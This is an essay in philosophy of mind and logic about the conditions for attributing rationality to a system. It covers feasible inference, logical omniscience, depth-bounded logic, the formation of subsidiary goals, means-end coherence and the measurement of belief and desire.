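Cherniak therefore proposed a minimal inference condition, under which an agent would make some, but not necessarily all, of the inferences that are apparently appropriate given its beliefs and desires. Cherniak (1981), in *Feasible Inferences*, describes the required competence as having a "cluster structure". An agent must be able to make some inferences, but there is no particular inference that it must be able to make.

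On its own, the requirement to make "some" inferences is very weak, since a system could meet it by making a handful out of millions. Cherniak's theory of feasible inferences also ranks inferences by difficulty. The harder an inference is for an agent, the less likely the agent is to make it. He conjectured that the easiest is the step from "p and q" to "p". If a system makes a hard inference, an interpreter can expect it to make the easier ones too.

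Cherniak thought that reflection alone could show very little of a typical human's ordering of inferences by difficulty to hold for every agent. We can imagine a machine that follows fifty "if … then" sentences without error but stumbles over a double negative. An interpreter of such a machine has to work out its ordering while she interprets it. She could excuse any failure by attributing it to an unfamiliar ordering, but only as long as the ordering she proposes also holds in new cases.

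### How easy steps add up

The natural requirement that a system accept whatever follows in one easy step from what it already accepts is as demanding as deductive closure. Under this requirement, a system that accepts "It is raining" and "If it is raining, the streets are wet" must also accept "The streets are wet".

To prove this, take a proof system for propositional logic, the logic of "not", "and", "or" and "if". Choose a complete system, one in which every consequence of a set of premises has a proof. In one standard version, a proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is a premise, a simple axiom, or the result of applying modus ponens (the rule that yields "q" from "p" and "if p then q") to earlier sentences. Suppose that an agent accepts the premises, the axioms, and everything that follows from what it accepts by one use of modus ponens.

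1. The agent accepts the first line of any proof, since that line must be a premise or an axiom.
2. Suppose the agent accepts every line up to line k. If line k + 1 is a premise or an axiom, the agent accepts it. Otherwise it follows in one step from earlier lines, all of which the agent accepts, so the agent accepts it too.
3. By induction, the agent accepts every line of the proof, including the last.

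Every consequence is the last line of some proof, so the agent accepts every consequence. Bjerring and Skipper call this the collapse result in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*. The result doesn't depend on any theory of what beliefs are.

It does depend on taking the requirement to be about what the agent already accepts. Haugeland asked only for an ability, and an agent that can always take one more step may not have taken them all. Even so, a questioner could get such an agent to accept a theorem it would never have reached alone, by asking it about each line of a long proof. Most of the credit would go to the questioner for knowing what to ask.

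Hoek instead restricts direct consequences to those that take no effort to draw, so that even a long series of them takes none. His model case is the step from a conjunction to its parts. Anyone who thinks that tigers and zebras are striped already thinks that tigers are striped. Repeating the step never leads to a remote consequence, because the parts of the parts were all in the original sentence.

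Even this small concession leads to omniscience if we count two beliefs as the same whenever they are true in exactly the same circumstances. Suppose p entails q, however remotely. Then "p" and "p and q" are true in the same circumstances, so anyone who believes p also believes "p and q" and, by the step from a conjunction to its parts, believes q. Hoek concludes that two beliefs can differ even if they are true in exactly the same circumstances.

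### Where a subtle contradiction can hide

In the standard formal model of knowledge, an agent knows whatever is true in every possible world that its information leaves open. The logical consequences of what it knows are also true in all those worlds, so it knows them too. The logician Jaakko Hintikka and others tried to avoid this result by adding impossible worlds, in which laws of logic fail. But if these worlds can break any law at all, the model allows an agent to know "p and q" without knowing p, and it no longer represents any logical ability.

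Bjerring and Skipper argue that making the impossible worlds obey a weaker logic doesn't help much, because the agent then becomes omniscient about the weaker logic. They mention a program that generates proofs in ordinary propositional logic. The program runs out of time and memory, but it is still reasoning in ordinary logic.

The model seems to need worlds that are impossible in subtle ways but never in blatant ones. Bjerring's *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience* quotes a letter in which the philosopher David Lewis wrote that he reasoned about subtly impossible situations, and gave them up when they led to blatant impossibilities, but that he didn't understand the distinction. Bjerring made it exact by calling a set of sentences blatantly inconsistent if a contradiction follows from it in at most one step, and subtly inconsistent if deriving a contradiction takes more than one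 step.

Consider these four sentences:

- It is Monday.
- It is a holiday.
- If it is Monday then, if it is a holiday, the museum is shut.
- The museum is not shut.

Reaching a contradiction takes two uses of modus ponens, so the set is subtly inconsistent. But a world in the usual sense is complete, which means that for every sentence, it contains either that sentence or its negation. A world that contains our four sentences must therefore also contain either "If it is a holiday, the museum is shut" or its negation, and either one makes the inconsistency blatant. The conditional, together with "It is a holiday", contradicts the fourth sentence in one step. The first and third sentences together contradict the negation in one step.

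Bjerring proved that every complete inconsistent set of sentences contains a blatant inconsistency. Suppose a complete set contains no blatant inconsistency. Then it never contains both a sentence and its negation, and it contains "if A then B" exactly when it lacks A or contains B, because any other arrangement would allow a one-step contradiction. If we call the simplest sentences in the set true and all other simple sentences false, these two facts match the truth-table rules for "not" and "if", from which the other connectives can be defined. Every sentence in the set therefore comes out true, so the set is consistent.

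The remaining option is incomplete worlds, which can leave the sentence about holidays open. Bjerring considers this promising but doubts that every gap is acceptable. A world that contains "A and B" but leaves A open hardly seems a genuine possibility for a competent reasoner. Like Lewis, he ends by saying that he doesn't know how to draw the line. His proof is about models, but it also suggests to interpreters that whether a consequence is obvious may depend on which questions have come up. The contradiction about the museum stays hidden only while nobody asks whether the museum shuts on holidays.

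### A blurred limit or a number of steps

Jago (2013), in *The Problem of Rational Knowledge*, thinks we cannot draw the line between obvious consequences and the rest because it is vague. By the collapse argument, anyone who isn't omniscient must fail to know some trivial consequence of what she knows, a failure Jago calls an epistemic oversight. Yet if we attribute a particular oversight to someone, we seem to accuse her of irrationality.

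Jago compares this with a box of sweets at a party. Taking three isn't greedy and taking a thousand is, but nobody can name the smallest number that would be greedy. In the same way, he argues, a person's knowledge ends somewhere along a proof, but no particular step is definitely where it ends. If something follows trivially from what she definitely knows, then either she knows it or it is indeterminate whether she does. If Jago is right, Haugeland could not have made "obvious" precise without misdescribing it.

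Bjerring and Skipper reply with a simple machine that accepts p1, "if p1 then p2", "if p2 then p3" and so on, and can apply modus ponens only once. Its one trivial consequence is p2, which it hasn't yet drawn, so it has a definite oversight. Jago might answer that the machine believes p2 implicitly, since his test for implicit belief is whether an agent would assent if asked. But then the machine has a definite oversight at p3 instead. It would not assent to p3, which follows in one step from p2 and "if p2 then p3", which it also accepts. So a limit on inference can be sharp when a designer has set it. In people the limit is probably blurred because their effort and attention vary, not because of what "obvious" means.

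Their own proposal is to count steps, using a fixed set of inference rules and a number n. A consequence is trivial if someone can reach it from the premises in at most n applications of the rules. A competent agent need not already believe the trivial consequences of its beliefs, but must be able to come to believe them within n steps. Asking the agent whether q can prompt it to infer q and answer yes, although it didn't believe q a moment earlier. The steps add up, so if an agent can reach p in one step and "if p then q" in two, it can reach q in four, because modus ponens takes one more.

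This is close to what Haugeland asked for, and it avoids the collapse, since an ability to take n steps doesn't imply an ability to take n more. But Bjerring and Skipper deliberately leave both the rules and the number of steps open. An inference that takes one step under a rich set of rules may take ten under a sparse one. They also accept that an inference can be trivial for a logician and hard for a first-year student. Their example is the inference from "if not q then not p" to "not both p and not q".

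A count of steps also leaves out the work of finding them. If a reasoner has twenty possible moves at each stage, there are 3.2 million sequences of five moves, and perhaps only one leads to the conclusion. We also can't judge difficulty by how a sentence looks. Bjerring gives the example of a conjunction that combines the negation of a sentence with ten repetitions of that sentence. It is obviously false, though it is much longer than many subtle contradictions. "Every even number from four upwards is the sum of two primes" is short and simple, but neither it nor its negation is obviously false.

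### Counting suppositions

The logician Marcello D'Agostino and his collaborators offer the most exact candidate for a definition of obvious consequence. They measure how far a reasoner has to go beyond the information it has, rather than how many steps it takes. In *An Informational View of Classical Logic*, D'Agostino (2015) distinguishes actual information, which an agent holds and can use, from virtual information, which the agent only supposes for the sake of argument, as when someone says, "Suppose he took the train."

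The theory starts by changing what "true" and "false" stand for in truth tables. A sentence counts as true if the agent has the information that it is true, as false if the agent has the information that it is false, and otherwise as undetermined. This is the table for "p or q":

| | q true | q false | q undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| p true | true | true | true |
| p false | true | false | undetermined |
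| p undetermined | true | undetermined | undetermined or true |

The last cell allows two values, an idea D'Agostino takes from Quine. If we see a small animal dart across the floor, we may know that it is a mouse or a chipmunk without knowing which. But if we have no information about whether it is a mouse or whether it is in the kitchen, we usually have none about whether at least one of these is true.

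A sentence follows at depth 0 if it is true on every assignment of values that respects the tables and makes the premises true. Take the premises "p or q" and "not p". The second makes p false, so we look along the middle row of the table for "or". In that row, "p or q" is true only when q is true. So q follows at depth 0 without the reasoner supposing anything.

In ordinary logic, r follows from "p or q", "if p then r" and "if q then r". But the tables for "or" and "if" both allow a sentence to be true when its two parts are undetermined. If p, q and r are all undetermined, all three premises can therefore be true, so r does not follow at depth 0.

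To reach r, the reasoner has to split the problem into cases. If p is true, r follows from "if p then r". If p is false, q is true, as in the previous example, and r follows from "if q then r". Since p must be either true or false, r is true. The reasoner made one split, so the inference has depth 1. If one of the cases needed a further split, the depth would be 2, and so on.

In D'Agostino, Finger and Gabbay's *Semantics and proof-theory of depth bounded Boolean logics*, these systems form a sequence that approaches ordinary propositional logic as the permitted depth grows. Every valid propositional inference appears at some depth, because splitting into cases by whether each of its basic sentences is true or false always shows that it is valid. With thirty basic sentences, though, that could mean 2^30 cases, which is more than a billion.

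A procedure is tractable if the time it needs is at most some fixed power of the length of the problem. If P ≠ NP, as is widely conjectured, no tractable procedure decides every inference in propositional logic. As D'Agostino and Solares-Rojas explain, there is a tractable procedure for depth 0 and for each fixed depth above it, although the time needed rises with the depth. First-order logic, which adds "all" and "some", has no general decision procedure, even an impractically slow one. D'Agostino, Larese and Modgil (2025) extend the depth-bounded approach to it in *Extending Depth-Bounded Reasoning to First-Order Logic*.

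Depth 0 also avoids the collapse because its moves don't form a complete system. We can apply them as often as we like and never reach conclusions that need a case split. But repeated inference at depth 3 would bring the collapse back. A standard set of axioms for propositional logic uses at most three letters in each axiom, so a reasoner can verify any of them with three nested splits. An agent required to accept everything it could reach at depth 3, then everything it could reach from there, and so on, would have all the axioms and modus ponens. A bound on depth therefore has to apply to the whole inference from the original commitments.

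Is depth 0, then, what "obvious" means? D'Agostino doesn't claim so much. He notes that agents may overlook even easy consequences, and that drawing them uses up resources, and he sets both matters aside. Some cases show how far depth can be from difficulty:

| Inference | Depth |
|---|---|
| A chain of a hundred uses of modus ponens | 0 |
| "p or q", so "q or p" | 1 |
| He came by bus or by train. If he came by bus, he is late. If he came by train, he is late. So he is late. | 1 |
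| "If not q then not p", so "not both p and not q" | 1 |

Most people would lose their place in the chain long before the end. Few would hesitate over the inference about the bus and the train, and swapping the two sides of "or" hardly feels like an inference. That swap has depth 1 because the tables fix the value of "q or p" separately from that of "p or q" when both parts are undetermined. Depth is a good measure of one source of difficulty, the need to keep track of suppositions. It doesn't account for length, wording or practice, which psychologists' experiments show matter a great deal in human reasoning.

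### Asking the right question

A consequence can be easy to draw from one direction and hard from another. Most adults can check in a few seconds that 7 times 13 is 91, but many would say that 91 is prime if asked. Notation makes a similar difference. 48 × 25 is a manageable calculation in our numerals, but a Roman clerk would probably have used an abacus to multiply XLVIII by XXV.

Robert Stalnaker, whom Jago quotes, holds that a person can be disposed to act on a belief in one kind of context but not in another. Memory partly explains this. Hoek describes Joe, who knows that he has to go to Sarah's birthday party and that her birthday is this Wednesday, but hasn't concluded that his Wednesday evening is taken. The inference would be trivial if he thought of both facts at the same time. Jago points out that memory can't be the whole explanation, since someone trying to prove a theorem may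 have all the premises written in front of her and still not see what follows.

On Hoek's own account, a belief is partly defined by the question it answers. Believing that Paul is going to Paris next week in answer to "When is Paul going to Paris?" differs from believing it in answer to "Where is Paul going next week?" A question divides up the possibilities. "What date is it?" divides them by day and "What month is it?" by month. One question is part of another if each of its answers groups together answers to the other, as March groups together thirty-one dates. Hoek's main rule is that a rational agent's view on a question must match its views on all of that question's parts. So anyone who believes that it is 13 March, in answer to "What date is it?", also believes that it is March.

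The rule explains cases that a list of inference rules handles badly. It is hard to find a logical form that makes "It's evening" a direct consequence of "It's 8:30 pm", but the question about the part of the day is part of the question about the time. The rule also allows for ordinary failures to draw a consequence. Emma thinks that the car keys are nowhere in the house, but she may not believe that they aren't in the second drawer of the cabinet by the door, because she hasn't considered that drawer. King William III believed that he could avoid war with France but had no belief about avoiding nuclear war, since he lacked the concept.

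Hoek claims that his account draws a sharp line between minimal rationality and irrationality, whereas proposals based on rules and steps have to draw it arbitrarily. But some of the consequences his rule covers don't look easy to draw. By the definition just given, whether the number on a raffle ticket is prime seems to be part of the question of what the number is, since "prime" and "not prime" each group together complete answers. Yet someone can read a seven-digit number off her ticket without seeing whether it is prime. One could reply that she hasn't yet considered that question, but if she does, she will still need to do some arithmetic. To apply the account, an interpreter must also know which questions a system has considered, which is hard to discover when the system's mind, if it has one, is unfamiliar.

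### The Tortoise's notebook

All these proposals treat drawing a consequence as something a system does. In *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), Lewis Carroll showed why it has to be. The Tortoise accepts two premises from Euclid:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

But the Tortoise won't accept the conclusion (Z) that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks him to grant that if A and B are true, Z must be true (C). The Tortoise grants it, and Achilles writes it in his notebook. The Tortoise now accepts A, B and C, but still not Z. So Achilles asks him to accept that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true (D). The Tortoise grants that too, and they carry on until the notebook is nearly full.

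At some point a reasoner must go from the premises to the conclusion without adding another premise. If every inference first required a premise connecting the existing premises to the conclusion, that premise would need another to connect it, and the reasoner would never reach the conclusion, even though each added premise is true. Likewise, a formal system needs at least one rule as well as its axioms. Storing the sentence "Modus ponens is valid" in a machine's memory would not by itself enable the machine to use modus ponens.

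An interpreter therefore has to look at what a system goes on to accept or do to establish that it draws obvious consequences, because finding the principles of logic among its commitments isn't enough. Quine's suspicion of mistranslation also applies to the Tortoise's "if". A single refusal proves little, but if the Tortoise refused every step from "if p then q" and "p" to "q", in what he did as well as what he said, Achilles would have no reason to think that he means *if* by the word.

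### Conclusions that new information cancels

The examples so far have come from deductive logic, but Haugeland's requirement covers common-sense inference of all kinds. Harman distinguishes implication from inference. Implication is a relation between sentences, where some cannot all be true unless another is. Inference is a change in what someone accepts. Suppose I believe that there is milk if the shop delivered this morning, and that the shop delivered. These beliefs imply that there is milk, but I open the fridge and see none. I should then give up one of the two beliefs rather than conclude that there is milk. The implication still holds, but it doesn't determine how I should change my mind.

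Harman concluded that logic has no special relation to reasoning. De Benedetto and Marra disagree. They hold that logic creates real obligations, but that other considerations, such as limits on time and memory, can outweigh them. They also describe principles that other philosophers have proposed to connect logic with reasoning. Under one of these, someone who believes the premises and considers the conclusion has a reason to believe it. Restricting the principle to conclusions under consideration deals with Harman's worry about cluttering the mind with trivial consequences. These writers are asking what people ought to believe, which is a different question from what an interpreter must find. But an interpreter should still recognize that a system that doesn't accept an obvious consequence of its commitments may have responded perfectly well, by dropping one of them.

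A deeper difference between everyday inference and deduction is that new information can overturn everyday conclusions. If a conclusion follows deductively from some premises, it still follows when we add more. Logicians call this property monotonicity, and Bjerring and Skipper assume it in their results. If I hear that Tweety is a bird, I conclude that Tweety can fly. If I then hear that Tweety is a penguin, I drop that conclusion, although I still believe that Tweety is a bird. Such conclusions hold by default, meaning in the absence of contrary information.

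A typical rule in Raymond Reiter's default logic, published in 1980, lets a system that accepts that something is a bird conclude that it can fly, provided this is consistent with everything else the system accepts. To apply the rule correctly, the system has to check for consistency as well as check the premises, whereas modus ponens requires only the premises. In first-order logic, no mechanical procedure can determine in every case whether a set of sentences is consistent. A single step of default reasoning can therefore be harder to check than a long deduction, so people and machines must be using shortcuts.

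Defaults can also conflict. Someone who thinks that the bakery normally opens on Saturdays and normally shuts on public holidays may have no obvious conclusion to draw about whether it is open on a holiday that falls on a Saturday.

Before a system can apply any of this knowledge, it has to find the relevant pieces. Haugeland and Pagondiotis discuss an example of this problem, proposed by Yehoshua Bar-Hillel in 1960, in the interview *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*. A program has to translate "The box was in the pen" into a language with different words for a writing pen and a playpen. A person knows that boxes don't normally fit inside fountain pens, and chooses the playpen. We could store the sizes of boxes and pens in the program, but it would still need a way to determine that size matters here, and not colour, price or who owned the box. Trying every combination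 of facts is hopeless, since ten thousand facts make about 50 million pairs and 167 billion groups of three.

Context makes the problem harder. If "They never found the microfilm" comes before the sentence, the box may be a tiny one hidden in a fountain pen after all, though nothing about boxes or pens has changed. Haugeland said in 2006 that research on programs built from explicitly stored symbols had struggled with this problem for at least a generation, with results that were "never better than dismal". His verdict was about those programs. Language models work differently, learning from large amounts of text, and experiments are needed to find out how well they draw such inferences. But a system could be good at finding what is relevant even if no one, including its makers, could say what relevance is.

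Background information also limits what an interpreter can conclude from one failure to draw a consequence. Someone might hear that the kettle has been on for ten minutes but not expect the water to be hot. He may have missed something obvious, or he may believe that the power is off. The interpreter can always make sense of him by attributing a belief of this kind, but that belief has consequences of its own. If he thinks the power is off, he shouldn't expect the lamp to work either.

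## What counts as forming subsidiary goals?

We can't predict what a man will do just from his belief that the power is off. If he wants tea, he should look at the fuse box or use a neighbour's kettle, but if he doesn't want anything, he can stay in his chair. Beliefs affect what a system does only in combination with its goals, so Haugeland's rationality condition has to cover both.

Suppose someone claims that a certain state of a cleaning robot is a desire to reach its charger. The battery is low, the charger is in view and the floor is clear, but the state never makes the robot move towards the charger, signal for help or do anything else that might get it there. We then have no more reason to call the state a desire to reach the charger than a desire to find the cat, and the claim has no more support than the claim that "9" means three under Scheme A.

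People want things they can do nothing about, such as rain for the garden. These wants usually still make some difference to what people do, since the gardener checks the forecast and would take any chance to make it rain. But in *Mental Reality* (1994), the philosopher Galen Strawson imagined the Weather Watchers, creatures rooted to the ground that hope for sunshine but can't act at all. If they are possible, a desire need not include any tendency to act on it. Intention is harder to separate from action, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) mentions the view that some tendency to take suitable means is part of what it is to intend, desire or act. Even if the Weather Watchers are possible, their behaviour would give an interpreter no reason to attribute one hope to them rather than another.

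### Sixteen goals for one formula

The General Problem Solver (GPS), which Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon began developing in 1957, formed subsidiary goals by means-ends analysis. The program compared its present state with the goal and looked for an operator, an action available to it, that would reduce the difference. If it couldn't yet apply the operator, it made meeting the operator's preconditions a subgoal and treated that subgoal the same way. In Newell and Simon's example, a parent wants to get his son to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car can reduce, but the car needs a new battery, so getting one becomes a subgoal.

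In one of the program's logic exercises, it has to turn "R and (if not P then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". The trace in *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* amounts to this:

| Present formula | Difference from the goal | Operator tried | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| R and (if not P then Q) | R is on the wrong side | Swap the two sides of "and" | (if not P then Q) and R |
| (if not P then Q) and R | "if" instead of "or" | Turn an "and" into an "or" | Rejected |
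| (if not P then Q) and R | "if" instead of "or" | Turn an "if" into an "or" | (P or Q) and R |
| (P or Q) and R | P and Q are in the wrong order | Swap the two sides of "or" | (Q or P) and R |

In the second row, GPS has no "and" where the operator needs one, so it would first have to turn the "if" into an "and", which is a new subgoal. It rejects this subgoal as no easier than its current goal and tries another operator. Forming subsidiary goals sensibly includes rejecting some of them, since a system that pursued every conceivable means would make no progress.

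GPS numbers sixteen goals in this exercise. They count as goals because the program uses each one to select its next step, and stops when it has produced a match. The label "goal" proves nothing, since the programmers could have printed "item 7" instead of "goal 7" without changing the run. The method also depends on people having specified the possible states, the differences that matter and the operators that reduce them, whereas a task like getting a child to nursery school doesn't come with those specifications.

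### What an observer can work out

An interpreter of an unfamiliar system usually has no trace to read, but *The Knowledge Level* (Newell, 1980) describes how to attribute goals without one. Computer scientists describe the same machine at several levels, for example as circuits or as a program that manipulates symbols. Newell proposed a level above the program, at which the machine is an agent with goals, knowledge and a set of possible actions. One law governs behaviour at this level, the principle of rationality: if an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it will select that action.

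Newell then defined knowledge as whatever an observer can ascribe to an agent so that the principle of rationality yields the agent's behaviour. To apply this, the observer imagines having the agent's goals, looks at the surroundings they share, and works out what she would do. Suppose a delivery robot usually takes the lift to the post room but takes the ramp whenever the lift is broken. She can explain this by ascribing to it the goal of reaching the post room and knowledge of the lift's condition. If the robot one day waits for an hour at a broken lift, she has to revise either the goal or the knowledge she ascribed. Newell remarks that goals are relatively stable, so evidence about them accumulates across occasions.

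The principle leaves many actions undecided, and Newell added further principles. If two actions both lead to a goal, the agent selects both as acceptable. If it has two goals, it selects the actions that serve both. Take a commuter who wants to arrive by nine and spend less than five pounds. A taxi, a train or a bicycle would be quick enough, and a bus, a bicycle or walking would be cheap enough, so she should cycle. But if it's raining and she also wants to arrive dry, no action serves all three goals. The observer then has to add preferences among the goals and, if the bus is sometimes quick enough, a rule for dealing with risk.

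Newell denied that any series of additions would lead to a principle that always determines what an agent will do. His example was Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?*, in which a man must open one of two doors. One hides a tiger, and the other a beautiful woman he will have to marry. The princess who loves him finds out which is which and signals him to open a particular door, but Stockton doesn't reveal whether she has sent him to the tiger or to her rival. According to Newell, we might not be able to tell even from a complete account of her knowledge and goals, because her goals conflict and she need not have any higher principle that settles the conflict.

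A theorist could close the gap by giving the princess a ranking of all possible outcomes in all possible situations. Newell objected that this "actually abandons the enterprise". The ranking would specify her choices directly, and her knowledge of how actions lead to goals would no longer explain those choices.

Kirsh (1983), in *Representation and Rationality*, defended attributing knowledge to a system as a description of its real states, but doubted that this kind of research could deal with deliberation. A well-defined task such as vision limits what a system needs to know, but when someone is deciding what to do, almost any fact might matter. An observer of the commuter may fail to predict her choice because a friend is waiting at the bus stop.

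### Kill the rival or give up the throne

Philosophers have looked for a narrower requirement that holds whatever else an agent wants. Someone is means-end incoherent if she intends an end and believes that she will achieve it only if she intends a certain means, but does not intend that means. Believing that the means would work is not enough. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who intends to go to Alaska and believes that flying would get her there isn't incoherent if she refuses to fly, because she may intend to go by sea. A dentist who believes that she can't remove a tooth without causing pain need not intend the pain, although she must intend to use her instruments. An agent also need not intend every necessary means immediately. A new doctoral student can wait until her thesis is finished before she forms the intention to submit her final paperwork.

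Michael Bratman and John Broome, two of the philosophers who have done most to develop this requirement, both criticised the simplest way of stating it. Consider a ruler who intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. There are two ways to state what coherence requires of him:

- Narrow scope: if he has that intention and that belief, he is required to intend to kill his rival.
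- Wide scope: he is required to do at least one of three things, namely intend to kill his rival, not intend to stay in power, or not believe that the one depends on the other.

Under the narrow version, he is required to intend murder as long as he intends to rule. Giving up the throne would make that requirement lapse, but wouldn't satisfy it. Under the wide version, giving up the throne is one way of doing what rationality requires.

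If people ought to do what rationality requires of them, the narrow version implies that the ruler ought to intend murder merely because power is his goal. Rippon, in *In Defense of the Wide-Scope Instrumental Principle*, calls this the bootstrapping problem and defends the wide version as the solution. He points out that limiting the requirement to ends people ought to have would leave us unable to explain what is rational about good planning for bad ends. An interpreter needs such an explanation, because a burglar's careful preparations are excellent evidence of what he intends.

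The wide version also has problems, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* describes. One is that the wide version treats the three ways of becoming coherent alike, though they don't seem equally rational. If the ruler stops believing that he needs to kill his rival only because the belief is inconvenient, that is wishful thinking. Another problem arises if he can't change either his end or his belief, because he can then become coherent only by intending murder. The wide version then implies that he ought to intend murder, given the further principle that one ought to take any necessary means to doing what one ought to do. Defenders of the wide version can reject that principle, or deny that he still has a reason to be coherent once he has lost control over his ends.

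These disputes are about what people ought to intend, but the wide version also describes the interpreter's evidence better. Suppose the ruler spares his rival. He may have given up on power, discovered another way to keep it, or become incoherent. If he is still bribing the generals, he probably hasn't given up. The interpreter would be wrong to expect him to kill whenever he had the end and the belief the day before, because people often drop a goal when they learn what it requires.

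On its own, however, the wide version is far too easy to satisfy. A stone satisfies it because it intends nothing. A system that dropped every supposed goal as soon as it needed a means would also satisfy it, but would give an interpreter no reason to attribute goals to it. The interpreter also needs to see the system take means to its goals, at least in simple cases. Haugeland's condition adds this by requiring a system to form subsidiary goals and solve suitably simple problems.

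### Unsuitable means and postponed plans

A system can have a goal without taking every means to it. There is usually more than one way to achieve something, and a shopper who wants beans has no reason to take the left-hand can rather than an identical one on the right. An effective means can also be unacceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions someone who could fly to a job in Alaska, but only by spending more than the job pays, and someone who could improve college policy only by killing an old don who vetoes every change. These people can decline the means and still want the job or the reform.

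A step towards a subgoal may even defeat the original goal. In an example by Ryan Millsap, Kenny wants to bake both a loaf and a cake. He could bake a giant loaf, but this would use up all the flour. A system that considered each subgoal in isolation could successfully bake the giant loaf and then be unable to bake the cake.

Agents also have to predict their own behavior. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter imagined Professor Procrastinate, who ought to review a book and must first accept the commission, but would probably never write the review if he accepted. He may care a good deal about the book and decline because he knows his own habits, and an observer may wrongly conclude that he doesn't care. If he accepts and then spends every evening watching television, this may be weakness of will, which Davidson counted as irrational but still intelligible.

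Nobody can plan every step in advance, so Bratman's theory of intention treats plans as partial. Someone can decide today to visit her sister in June and leave the choice of train until May. But an interpreter who sees that she hasn't bought a ticket can't immediately tell whether she has sensibly put off the choice or her goal has no effect on what she does.

The list of exceptions to this condition has no obvious end. A system may not take a means to its goal because it has another one, the means would require too great a sacrifice, the step would spoil a different part of the plan, it can wait, or its will is weak. Each exception written into the condition would give the interpreter another way to excuse a failure.

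### The same choice from different minds

An interpreter has the same freedom with the acts a system does perform, because almost any act can serve almost any desire given a suitable belief. For example, a man crosses the road as a dog approaches. He may think it bites and want to avoid being bitten. He may think it is timid and want to avoid frightening it. Or he may want to be bitten and believe that the dog attacks only people on the other pavement.

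The problem remains when we measure beliefs and desires in numbers. Suppose a traveller pays £10 to insure her bag. If she compares costs with expected benefits, she buys the policy when p × v is greater than 10, where p is the probability she gives to losing the bag and v is what the cover would be worth to her, in pounds, if she lost it. She might think the chance is 0.2 and value the cover at £100, or think it is 0.02 and value the cover at £1,000. The expected benefit is £20 either way, so we can't tell from her purchase which combination of belief and desire she has.

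In *Truth and Probability*, written in 1926, Frank Ramsey showed how a larger set of choices could separate the two. A simplified version of his method has three steps.

1. Find an event that the agent considers exactly as likely as not. Suppose that she prefers a bicycle to a pencil, and doesn't care in itself how a coin lands. Offer her "bicycle if heads, pencil if tails" or "pencil if heads, bicycle if tails". If she is indifferent, then p × u(bicycle) + (1 − p) × u(pencil) equals p × u(pencil) + (1 − p) × u(bicycle), where p is her probability for heads and u is how much she values each prize. This simplifies to (2p − 1) × (u(bicycle) − u(pencil)) = 0. Since she values the prizes differently, p must be ½.
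2. Use the coin to measure her desires. Set the bicycle at 100 and the pencil at 0. If she is indifferent between a radio and a coin toss for the bicycle or the pencil, the radio is worth 50. If she is indifferent between a kettle and a toss for the radio or the pencil, the kettle is worth 25.
3. Use these values to measure her other beliefs. Offer her "bicycle if it rains tomorrow, pencil if it doesn't". If she is indifferent between this and the kettle, her probability for rain is 25/100, or 0.25. (The method assumes that rain doesn't affect how much she wants either prize.)

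Nobody had to ask her how likely rain was or how much she wanted a radio. The results apply to her other choices too, and the numbers have to stay the same from one choice to the next. If similar bets show that she puts the chance of losing her bag at 0.02, her purchase implies that she values the cover at more than £500.

The method works only if her preferences fit together, and decision theorists state the conditions as axioms. She must be able to rank any two options. Her ranking must be transitive, so if she prefers A to B and B to C, she must prefer A to C. Prizes that she values equally must be interchangeable within a gamble. There must also be enough prizes to fill the gaps in the scale. Theorists can prove from such axioms that numbers for belief and desire exist. In Ramsey's system, the probabilities are unique, while the values are fixed once someone has chosen a zero and a unit,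 as with temperature. Because she also has to understand the offers, Davidson drew on Ramsey and on a later version by Richard Jeffrey so that his interpreter could work out desire together with belief and meaning.

### Maurice stays at home

Transitivity looks like the kind of exact requirement that an account of rationality needs. Ten options form 45 pairs, so there are 2^45, or about 35 trillion, patterns of strict preference. Only 10! = 3,628,800 of these are transitive, which is about one in ten million. A system that chose at random would therefore be very unlikely to produce a consistent ranking.

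With three options, there are eight possible patterns, and two of them go round in a circle. Broome, in *Weighing Goods* (1991), gives the example of Maurice, who is choosing a holiday:

| Choice | What Maurice prefers | His reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rome or mountaineering | Rome | Mountaineering frightens him |
| Home or Rome | Home | Sightseeing bores him |
| Mountaineering or home | Mountaineering | Staying at home would be cowardly |

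No numbers fit these preferences, because home would have to be worth more than Rome, Rome more than mountaineering, and mountaineering more than home. Maurice can reply that "home" is two different options. Staying at home is restful when the alternative is Rome, but cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering. The same choices then fit a ranking: a restful stay at home, Rome, mountaineering, and last a cowardly stay at home.

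Anyone could use this defence. If we describe each option partly by the alternative that the agent turned down, the three holidays become six options, two for each pair. No option now appears in more than one pair, so no chain of choices can return to its starting point. All eight patterns satisfy transitivity, and so would every pattern for any larger number of options. The axiom still holds, but an interpreter can't use it to rule anything out. Newell's objection to complete rankings applies here too, because the preferences now do little more than list the choices.

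Broome's solution is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. A reasonable person might care about cowardice, so Maurice may divide "home" into two outcomes. Whether the travel agent mentioned Rome before or after lunch would not by itself justify dividing it. But the axioms don't determine what it is reasonable to care about, so someone has to make that judgement to settle what the options are before the mathematics can be exact.

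An interpreter can check some of these decisions by looking for further consequences. If Maurice really wants to avoid being cowardly, he should be happy to stay at home when an avalanche closes the mountain, and he should sometimes accept other frightening challenges. If he does neither, she has probably invented the distinction to save her interpretation. But a very strange desire could also pass this test if it were strange in the same way every time.

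## How must a system deal with its own inconsistencies?

Maurice could also have got out of his circle by changing one of his preferences. The third part of Haugeland's rationality condition concerns such changes. It requires that a system tend to remove tensions, but not that it be consistent.

A consistency requirement would be too easy for some systems to meet and too hard for people. A notebook that contains only the sentence "It is Tuesday" is consistent, and so is a machine that never takes in anything new, but neither does anything that would help an interpreter choose between assignments of meanings. A person, however, can become inconsistent while reasoning sensibly. Hoek continues the story of Joe, who hasn't yet worked out that Sarah's birthday party takes up his Wednesday evening. Joe sensibly checks his diary, finds nothing written there, and concludes that he is free, which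 makes his beliefs inconsistent. Any system that draws only some of the consequences of its commitments, which is all Cherniak's minimal inference condition requires, will sometimes accept something that conflicts with a consequence it hasn't drawn.

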